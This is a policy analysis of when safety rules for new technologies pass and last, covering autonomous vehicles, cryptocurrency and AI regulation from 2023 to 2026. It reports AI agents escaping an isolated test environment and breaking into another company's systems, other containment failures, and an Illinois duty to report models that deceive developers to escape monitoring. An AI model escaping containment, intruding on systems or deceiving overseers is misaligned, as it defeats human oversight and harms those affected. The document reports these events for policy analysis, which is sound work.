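On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators later found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software never recognized her as a pedestrian. The operator had been watching a video on her phone. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days later. In Congress, the death helped to block a bill that would have relaxed standards. Senators became more reluctant to pass it, and its supporters failed to attach it to a spending law that December. No stricter bill took its place, but states kept more freedom to act because the federal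 bills failed. The case is therefore relevant to Hashim's fear that a weak AI law might forestall a better one.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, did not require companies to report crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance until June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death. Companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day. NHTSA issued the order under its existing powers, so it did not need a vote in Congress. In 2025, when driverless taxi services were growing again, it extended the deadline for serious crashes to five days and dropped some less serious ones from the order. As with recombinant DNA, the regulator loosened the rules while hopes were rising.

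The order proved useful when Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, had a serious accident in San Francisco. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying the vehicles were unsafe and the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA had left out the dragging, and it later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

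State officials acted even faster in 2026. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). In May 2026 its cars drove into construction zones, which led to restrictions and repairs. That November, three more of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around police who were holding back traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo responded by stopping freeway rides in every market,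 for the second time that year.

The DMV could respond within days because the legislature had given it the job 14 years earlier. It has also strengthened its rules as the industry has grown. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes regulations that let officials close an area during an emergency and require any automated vehicle already inside to leave. The same regulations allowed driverless trucks on the roads, which gave the industry a reason to accept the regulations.

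Texas and the federal government were also active on autonomous vehicle safety in 2026. In June, ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described a Texas law alongside reports of a Waymo car trying to enter a lane the wrong way and another driving into floodwater. Legislators had passed the law in 2025, before either incident. The federal rulemaking looks more like a response to failures. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road in order to address mishaps.

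### Cryptocurrency

Bitcoin, the oldest and largest cryptocurrency, peaked at about $1,100 in late 2013, almost $20,000 in December 2017 and about $69,000 in November 2021. Its price fell by more than three-quarters after each peak, then recovered, and it set new records in 2025. Google searches for bitcoin were highest in December 2017, so a legislator who tracked public attention would have dated the height of the boom almost four years earlier than one who tracked prices.

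New York's financial regulator held hearings on virtual currencies in January 2014, soon after the first of those price peaks. A month later Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that had handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, collapsed after losing hundreds of thousands of its customers' bitcoins. The regulator issued its licensing rule, known as the BitLicense, in June 2015, when bitcoin was worth about 80% less than at the peak. Companies serving New Yorkers had to hold enough capital, protect customers' assets and defend themselves against hackers. At least ten left the state instead. The industry has complained about the rule ever since, but the rule has stayed in force through two more crashes, even though its opponents could have had it removed without a vote in the legislature because a single agency had issued it.

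In May 2022 TerraUSD lost its value. It was a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency meant to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. It relied on trading with a sister currency instead of holding a dollar for every coin, and the two currencies together lost about $40 billion in value. In November customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, and about $8 billion was missing. FTX's American exchange had no BitLicense and did not accept New York customers, so the license requirement protected them from that loss. It was less effective for customers of Gemini, a New York company supervised by the same regulator. They had lent cryptocurrency through Gemini to another firm, which stopped repaying them that same month, and they did not get it back until 2024.

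The EU passed its main law during this slump. The European Commission had proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation in September 2020, partly because Facebook had announced plans for its own global currency. Negotiators agreed on the contents in June 2022, soon after TerraUSD failed and more than four months before FTX did. The European Parliament approved it in April 2023, and the rules for stablecoins and then for exchanges took effect during 2024. FTX's failure probably made the final vote easier, but it came too late to shape the law. The regulation is a good example of a law that was nearly ready when a disaster made people want it. It is also the clearest exception here to the idea that safety rules need high expectations for a technology.

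The United States had no such bill close to passage, and Congress did not pass a crypto law in response to the crash. The SEC used laws from the 1930s to sue the exchanges Binance and Coinbase in June 2023. This approach depended on who ran the agency. The SEC dropped both cases in 2025 under President Trump, when prices were near record highs and after an election that the industry had spent heavily to influence. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) notes that American crypto regulation can change with control of the White House. Falling expectations do not appear to have been the main threat to enforcement, since the SEC did not retreat in 2022.

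Congress finally passed the GENIUS Act in July 2025, the month bitcoin first exceeded $120,000. The act requires companies that issue stablecoins to back them fully with safe assets such as cash and short-term government debt, which would have ruled out TerraUSD's design. It also gave the industry the legal recognition it wanted. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, praised the act's "light-touch approach", according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published most of its rules under the act in October 2026. They cover reserves, redemption, audits and supervision, and take effect on January 18, 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). That is 18 months after the president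 signed the act, the same delay the SAFE AI Act would allow for most of its measures.

The industry could not repeat this success with the Clarity Act, a bill of more than 600 pages that would have set rules for most other cryptocurrencies. It would have given most of the oversight to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which critics thought was chosen because it is much smaller than the SEC. In September 2026 the bill needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate, but the vote was 49 to 50, with all the Democrats and four Republicans opposed. PYMNTS's *Crypto’s DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026) reported that the exchanges and banks then looked to the two agencies for rules.

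### Dates, peaks and fates

The table compares the main rules, and the failed federal bills on automated vehicles, with the peaks described above.

| Rule | Date | Position relative to the peak | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | June 1976 | About a year before the peak in congressional hearings | Much looser by 1981, still in force |
| US nanotechnology research act | December 2003 | Eight months before investors' enthusiasm faltered | Spending authority lapsed in 2008, research continued |
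| EPA's voluntary nanomaterials program | January 2008 | More than three years after | Ended within two years |
| EU rules on nanomaterials in cosmetics | November 2009 | Five years after | In force |
| EPA's nanomaterials reporting rule | January 2017 | Twelve years after | Took effect, mostly as a one-time duty |
| California's automated-vehicle law | September 2012 | Three years before Gartner's peak, six before Morgan Stanley's | In force, with stronger agency rules |
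| Federal automated-vehicle bills | 2017–2018 | Between those two peaks | Never passed |
| Federal crash-reporting order | June 2021 | Three years after the later peak | Looser since 2025 |
| New York's BitLicense | June 2015 | 18 months after the 2013 price peak | In force |
| EU crypto regulation | May 2023 | 18 months after the 2021 price peak | In force |
| US stablecoin law | July 2025 | In a month of record prices | Main duties start in January 2027 |

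Three of the ten rules that governments adopted came within about a year of a peak, and one of those, the nanotechnology act, funded research without restricting anything. The count depends on how peaks are measured. The recombinant DNA guidelines, for example, came one year before the peak in hearings but four years before Genentech's stock market debut, which marks the peak if share prices are used instead.

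Four chosen cases can refute a universal claim, but they can't show how often something happens. The EU's crypto regulation shows that a safety rule can pass in a trough, and the BitLicense shows that one can survive several troughs. Premise 3 is harder to refute because the claim is only that safety rules pass "mainly" near peaks, and testing that requires knowing what proportion do. These four technologies are probably a poor sample of new technologies in general, because they are well known partly for the arguments over regulating them.

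## AI rules from 2023 to December 2026

Most AI safety rules are less than two years old, too new to show how long such laws last. But governments changed direction several times between 2023 and 2026, and each change gives some evidence about its cause. There are four common explanations. Governments may follow the public mood, or reverse course when a new party takes power. They may loosen rules because they fear that another country or its companies will get ahead, or tighten them after AI turns out to be more capable than expected.

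### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* on October 30, 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its main requirement for companies was that any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations tell the government about the training, the model's security and the results of safety tests. The order based this requirement on a Korean War law that lets presidents demand information from industry. At the time, no developer was known to have trained a model with that much computation.

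Most of the order assigned work to federal agencies. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), agencies completed every task due within 270 days on schedule. Apple also joined 15 companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting regular, but hadn't finished it when Biden left office.

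The order lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed a replacement directing agencies to remove policies he considered barriers to innovation.

The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up to test models at about the same time as the order, outlasted it under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The figure of 10²⁶ operations also survived, because state legislators copied it into their own bills. This fits Lowande and Poznansky's finding that successors mainly revoke orders with continuing effects.

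### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to control particular uses of AI such as facial recognition. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. The act became law in 2024.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If the model took more than 10²⁵ operations, or the Commission designates a smaller one as a systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking three models above the American threshold in May 2026, and about fifteen more between that threshold and the European one of 10²⁵. Among models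 whose training compute outsiders have estimated, the European rules therefore cover several times as many as the American rules.

The act describes these duties only broadly, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details, including outside evaluations. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model resembles one already considered safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Legislators had set that date two years earlier, and it did not change even though European governments became more worried about competitiveness.

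Most of the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, were also due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Parekh (2026), summarizing *New York Times* reporting in the newsletter *AI*, confirms that the EU has delayed some of the main high-risk rules. Europe retreated in a similar way on banking and supply chains after Coffee had praised its slowness.

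Enforcement also looks weak. Parekh reports that the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people and that a 60-member scientific panel on frontier models was appointed only in June 2026. The act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release in Europe, which is when several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, perhaps partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. A company could therefore comply with a narrow reading of the act and still leave regulators unaware of a serious failure.

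### From SB 1047 to a shared state model

California's SB 1047 was the most demanding frontier AI bill to pass an American legislature. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut these models down completely, and companies renting out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. CSIS reports that even European supporters of AI safety would have considered it too burdensome.

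Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that by covering only the largest models, the bill could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report, published in June 2025, that recommended more transparency.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by the same sponsor. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Its main duties apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. It has no shutdown requirement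 and puts no duties on companies that provide computing power. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluations to the bill in July 2025 but removed them before it passed.

California's experience with SB 1047 is close to what Freitas-Groff found in Congress, where failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. The bill's defeat delayed the state's frontier AI law by a year and probably changed its contents for much longer.

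New York weakened its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law drops the ban and lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It also lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier versions. It uses the same $500 million threshold as California, creates an office to oversee developers, and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027.

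Illinois reversed part of this trend. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and Dougherty (2026) reports that it was the first state law to require annual independent audits. Its whistleblower protections and a disclosure requirement start in January 2027, but the audits and safety frameworks don't start until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

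The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other or tying the auditor's fee to the audit's result. Auditors get access to unredacted documents. Developers must regularly send the state summaries of risks from models they use internally, which matters because a model can cause harm before its release. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test and greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

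But the audit mainly checks whether a company has followed the act and its own framework. A developer could write an undemanding framework, follow it and get a clean report. The fines are also small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $3 million in about half an hour.

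These limits help explain the lack of opposition. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (Varona, 2026) reports that the state House passed it unanimously in May. Companies that already publish safety frameworks had little to lose, and similar laws in three large states were easier for them to follow than three different ones.

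### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's AI act is the clearest case of a legislature repealing an AI law. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. It required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* records that the state postponed the start of enforcement from February to June 30, 2026.

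Elon Musk's company xAI sued before the new date, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on May 14.

The 2024 act therefore never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the new law, which starts in January 2027, removes the duty of care and relies mostly on notices to the people affected. People can correct wrong information about themselves and in some cases ask for a human review. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many industries are exempt and that individuals can't sue.

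The long delay before the act took effect gave its opponents two years to organize. Ragusa's idea that beneficiaries defend a law did not apply, because nobody was benefiting from the act yet. The delay was meant to give companies time to comply, but legislators used it to reconsider the whole approach.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress and the president have tried repeatedly to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. A second attempt, in that year's defense bill, also failed.

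Trump then used his existing powers to issue an order on December 11, 2025 that created the Justice Department task force on state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The following March, the White House (2026) used a legislative framework to ask Congress to override state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have created a federal system of licensed auditors in exchange for limits on state law. Congress has not passed it.

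*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) credits the December order with getting Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow their laws. There is a good case for this in Colorado, where the Justice Department intervened in court. The case is weaker for Texas, whose governor had signed a narrowed AI law in June 2025, six months before the order. The order also didn't stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act days later, or Illinois from adding audits the following summer. A president can pressure states to change their laws without Congress, but overturning those laws takes a court ruling or a federal statute.

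### The case for lighter rules

Supporters of looser AI rules mainly cite competition with China. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* treats American dominance in AI as a matter of national security. Supporters argue that if Chinese developers will build a dangerous capability anyway, a rule that slows American developers won't prevent it but will let a rival government get it first and have more say over how the world uses it. President Macron made a European version of this argument in 2025, saying that if the United States and China have all the leading companies, Europe may write the best rules and have no companies to apply them to.

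Their second argument is that the strictest large state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who never voted for its legislators, because a developer can't easily build a different model for every state. Thierer told Congress in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that legislators across the country were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, including over 130 in New York. Start-ups, which have few lawyers, would struggle most with fifty sets of rules.

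The third argument is that early rules tend to target the wrong thing. The EU started writing its AI Act before ChatGPT existed and later had to add rules for the models that now matter most. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) accepts a role for government but prefers compulsory transparency to detailed requirements, which it argues can't keep up with the technology.

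These arguments are much stronger against some rules than others. Colorado's act applied to many ordinary businesses that used AI, and it could have created the patchwork that Thierer feared. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois share most of their definitions and put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they hardly affect start-ups. The argument about China depends on how much a rule slows developers down. Publishing a safety framework might take a few weeks of staff time, while a licensing system could delay a model by months. But Thierer is right that large states can set a national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks these three already have.

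### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

Trump's officials had been loosening AI rules for more than a year when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws quickly changed the discussion. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order allowing the release of such models only after they were "proven" safe. According to CSIS, this was the first time the second Trump administration had considered reviewing models before release.

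According to the Hoover Institution, Trump then withdrew an ambitious draft of the order because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership. The order he signed in early June only set up a voluntary system for sharing models with federal evaluators before release, and it expressly ruled out any reading that would authorize compulsory licensing. CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

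Within two weeks, the government moved much closer to licensing. On June 12 it issued an export-control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Mythos or Claude Fable, a related model that Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier. It also asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", although no statute described how a company could get approval, what standard it had to meet or how long a decision should take.

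*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a *Politico* report in which executives at leading AI developers called the restrictions more damaging than anything Biden had proposed and asked for a formal framework. Many in the industry had donated to Trump's campaign because they expected him to leave AI alone. Their new position makes commercial sense because a company can plan around written rules, even strict ones, but not around a phone call from the White House the week before a launch.

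A less flattering explanation is that the executives asked for regulation because large companies can handle new rules more easily than small ones. In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Nick Gillespie compared their requests to Mark Zuckerberg's support for regulating social media in 2018. Zuckerberg had acknowledged that large companies have this advantage. Both explanations are probably partly true. Neither makes the executives' proposals bad, but legislators should expect those proposals to suit the companies that already lead the field.

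The episode also shows that government can intervene in AI even when legislation is blocked. Without a statute, officials used the powers they already had, in this case export controls, which are poorly suited to the purpose. Export controls separate users by citizenship, but the danger from a hacking model depends more on what a user intends to do with it.

### The September accord and the bills in Congress

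That July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI records that within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. Representative Ted Lieu proposed a compulsory kill switch but found too little support in Congress.

The administration responded with a voluntary accord on what it now calls "Super Intelligence", which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main subjects as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised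 the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them. Trump called the accord "almost a constitution", and KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes investors and founders celebrating it in San Francisco.

At first the accord had no firm dates. The task force responsible for it adopted a charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On December 3 it agreed with the companies on the deadlines reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By December 31 each company should have an internal safety team and an outside auditor, and should announce how it will keep its models out of systems they are not supposed to reach. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent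 board committee review their compliance by the same day.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired an auditor. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. Illinois will also let developers hire their own auditors, but it bans conflicts of interest and requires developers to publish a redacted audit report.

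Companies' record on earlier voluntary commitments gives reason to doubt that they will keep to the accord. In 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and act on them. CSIS cites an independent tracker that gave Anthropic a B– for keeping those promises and the other leading laboratories a C or worse. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has gone back on or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI campaigns for binding rules, so it has reason to stress such failures. Still, commercial pressure could easily lead companies to do the same with the accord.

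Congress has not turned any of this into law. Trahan and Obernolte drafted a bill on safety testing in April, but by late September it had stalled along with dozens of others. The chairman of the House committee that handles such bills expected no vote before 2027, so the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts are likely to lapse and return in the new Congress. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, writes that many members of the new Congress want strict rules but that a bill has to survive a possible veto. He sees this as an opening for a light federal law. Supporters of a stronger law might see such a compromise as the mistake Hashim warned about.

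### Testing the four explanations

The table sets the main changes against the four explanations.

| Change | Public mood | Change of party | Competition | Capability surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Concern had risen | None | Minor | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Little change | None | Fear of driving away companies | None that favored a veto |
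| Revocation of Biden's order, January 2025 | Little change | Yes | Rivalry with China | None before it |
| SB 53 and RAISE, late 2025 | Little change | None | Argued against them | No clear link |
| EU's proposed delay, November 2025 | No clear link | Partial, after the 2024 elections | Main reason | None |
| Colorado's repeal, May 2026 | No clear link | Only in Washington | Fear of losing business | Mythos, on an unrelated danger |
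| Restrictions on new models, June 2026 | Growing unease | None | Argued against them | Mythos |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Growing unease | None | Helped keep it voluntary | Failures to contain agents |

Public mood explains little of this. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50% in 2025. Federal policy reversed between those two surveys, while opinion hardly changed. By late 2026 the public was turning against parts of the industry. A *New York Times* poll found that 61% of likely voters opposed building data centers for AI, yet Congress still did not vote. Mood may have mattered more in the states, where legislators passed laws with large majorities, but similar majorities could have existed a year or two earlier.

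The change of party best explains the January 2025 revocation. The Republican platform had promised it the previous summer, and Trump carried it out within hours of taking office. This matches the research on party control and repeal. But the shift had begun under Biden. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points to an October 2024 speech in which his national security adviser presented the government mainly as a supporter of the AI industry.

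Party affiliation explains much less outside Washington. Democrats held the governorship and legislature in both California and Colorado throughout this period. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, while Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's AI act and later signed its replacement. EPIC notes that Polis also supported the Republican moratorium on state AI laws. Senators from both parties voted to remove the moratorium, with only one opposed.

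Officials cite competition more than anything else when they loosen rules, but constant competition can't by itself explain why policy changed direction. The United States was also competing with China when it tightened its rules in 2023 and again in June 2026. Competition could explain a change if the rivalry suddenly intensified. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, too late to have caused the revocation. But Trump soon called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and it may well have encouraged the loosening that followed.

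R1 also shows that a capability surprise doesn't always lead to stricter rules. It came from a foreign rival and looked like a reason to move faster. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in the same month that SB 1047 was vetoed, and the release didn't prevent the veto. Mythos differed in at least two ways. An American company controlled it, so the government could restrict it, and the danger was specific enough for officials to understand without a theory about future AI.

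The months after Mythos appeared are the best evidence for capability surprise as a cause of new restrictions, because so little else had changed. The president, his party and the rivalry with China were the same as before. His officials had spent 15 months removing rules, but within about ten weeks of the Mythos announcement they were restricting two companies' models, citing security. The administration had also fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year over military use of its models, which might explain some of the severity toward Anthropic but not the request to OpenAI.

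The surprise had a limited effect, however. It led to temporary restrictions and a voluntary system, but Trump rejected the stronger draft because of competition. Illinois also passed its law after Mythos, but the text follows laws that California and New York had already adopted. Two weeks before the Illinois House voted, Colorado repealed a law on discrimination, a danger that a model's hacking skill did not make more urgent. So a capability surprise seems to help mainly with rules against the danger it reveals.

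Beier and MacCarthy (2026) complain in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that leaders have swung between promoting AI, letting the industry regulate itself and requiring strict approval before release. New governments mostly loosened federal policy, new dangers mostly tightened it, and competition limited how far the tightening went. But this pattern is based on eight changes over three years, several of them connected, and another researcher could reasonably divide them differently.

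### Loosening during a boom

The 2025 loosening fits poorly with premise 4, which predicts that rules will be removed in a trough. Federal officials removed rules during an investment boom, when capital spending on AI was rising steeply. Share prices had not collapsed before the revocation.

Officials justified loosening AI rules by arguing that AI was too important to slow down. The Action Plan calls for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation" so that the country can win a race that officials expect to shape the economy and the balance of power. High expectations were the reason for loosening, much as in Baumgartner and Jones's wave of enthusiasm. Someone defending premise 4 could reply that expectations matter more than money, and that the loosening came as expectations fell, since Gartner had placed generative AI past its peak in August 2024 and in the trough a year later. But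 if disappointment had caused the loosening, officials should have argued that AI was too weak to need rules.

The EU's delay also came during the boom. European officials worried that their companies would miss out on AI, which suggests they did not expect it to fail. Colorado repealed its act in 2026, when planned spending was even higher. These cases don't show what would happen in a collapse, but they do show that governments can weaken AI rules without a trough.

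### Rules too young to judge

Only two of the rules have ended, and most of the others have barely begun.

| Rule | Adopted | Main duties begin | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | October 2023 | Early 2024 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Colorado's first act | May 2024 | Never | Replaced in May 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
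| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2024 | Originally August 2026 | Main duties postponed |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Not yet in effect |
| Colorado's second act | May 2026 | January 2027 | Not yet in effect |
| Illinois's frontier law | July 2026 | January 2027, audits in January 2028 | Not yet in effect |
| White House accord | September 2026 | December 2026 and January 2027 | Voluntary |

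The two rules that ended do not show that AI rules are unusually fragile. One was an executive order on a contested subject, which a new president could revoke alone. The other was a state law that had not begun to apply, so the state did not have to end anything already in operation. No state has yet repealed a frontier AI law, but the oldest is just over a year old, and in Ragusa's study the risk of repeal kept rising for ten years.

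SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models are the only rules here that have bound developers long enough for anyone to start observing compliance. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, which might be enough to show whether companies publish the required documents, but not whether those documents make a catastrophe less likely. The Commission has had the power to enforce the EU duties for only four months, less time than a serious investigation of a large company usually takes.

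Illinois's law will take the longest to assess because developers do not have to hire auditors until 2028, and the state's first public report on safety incidents is due on January 1, 2029, just before the current presidential term ends.

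## Choosing when to legislate and how to write the rule

Legislators will have to make more decisions about AI before anyone knows whether the rules of the past three years have worked. David Collingridge described this predicament in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can change a new technology fairly easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many businesses and customers rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the "dilemma of control", according to *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018).

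Expectations for a technology often peak while few people have it. A legislature that waits until later will know more about the technology but may find it harder to change. People who favor acting early and people who favor waiting can both cite this trade-off, known as Collingridge's dilemma, but it doesn't measure how much is lost either way. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge's dilemma much more often than they engage with it. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* denies that it is a true dilemma.

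### Knowledge and control in past cases

In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson compares the dilemma with several decades of regulation and finds that governments have often escaped it. He separates knowledge of a risk from the power to control it, and asks which was strong in each case. Pollution from new products was usually manageable because knowledge was good. A new engine may work in an unfamiliar way, but it still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand. Regulators let millions of dirty cars onto the road, then gradually made manufacturers reduce emissions. Parson counts this as a success only if the environment can recover from the damage done in the meantime.

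Regulators had strong control over nuclear power and civil aviation despite poor knowledge of the risks. Engineers couldn't calculate the chance of a rare disaster with much confidence, but competent organizations ran the systems, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. Regulators could therefore demand several layers of protection without knowing exactly which ones mattered. Governments also had strong control over recombinant DNA research, because it depended on public funding and a small community of scientists. Parson admits that luck may explain why this research caused no catastrophe.

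Governments had more trouble when the mechanism of harm was newly discovered. Chlorofluorocarbons were already in wide use when chemists found in the 1970s that they destroy ozone, so regulators had to settle the science and overcome industry opposition at the same time. Parson also expects trouble with technologies whose harm depends on how people use them, and with categories he considers vaguely defined, including AI. A rule written for a name that covers many different activities will catch some harmless ones and miss some dangerous ones.

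Frontier AI resembles several of these cases. A few companies train the most capable models in large data centers, so governments can control them in a similar way to nuclear plants, although AI companies accept strict regulation less readily. The harm from a finished model depends more on its users, and control becomes much weaker once thousands of people can run their own copies. This is a reason to regulate developers early and wait longer before writing rules for particular uses, such as hiring. The time available for regulating developers depends partly on how long the best models stay with a few companies, which may have little to do with the public mood.

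### Acting, waiting and preparing

Passing a rule at a peak makes sense if a legislature may soon lose the votes or the control. A scare may also correct an earlier mistake. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that people may demand too little protection before they notice a danger. In that case, a legislature that responds to public pressure may make fewer errors than one that ignores it.

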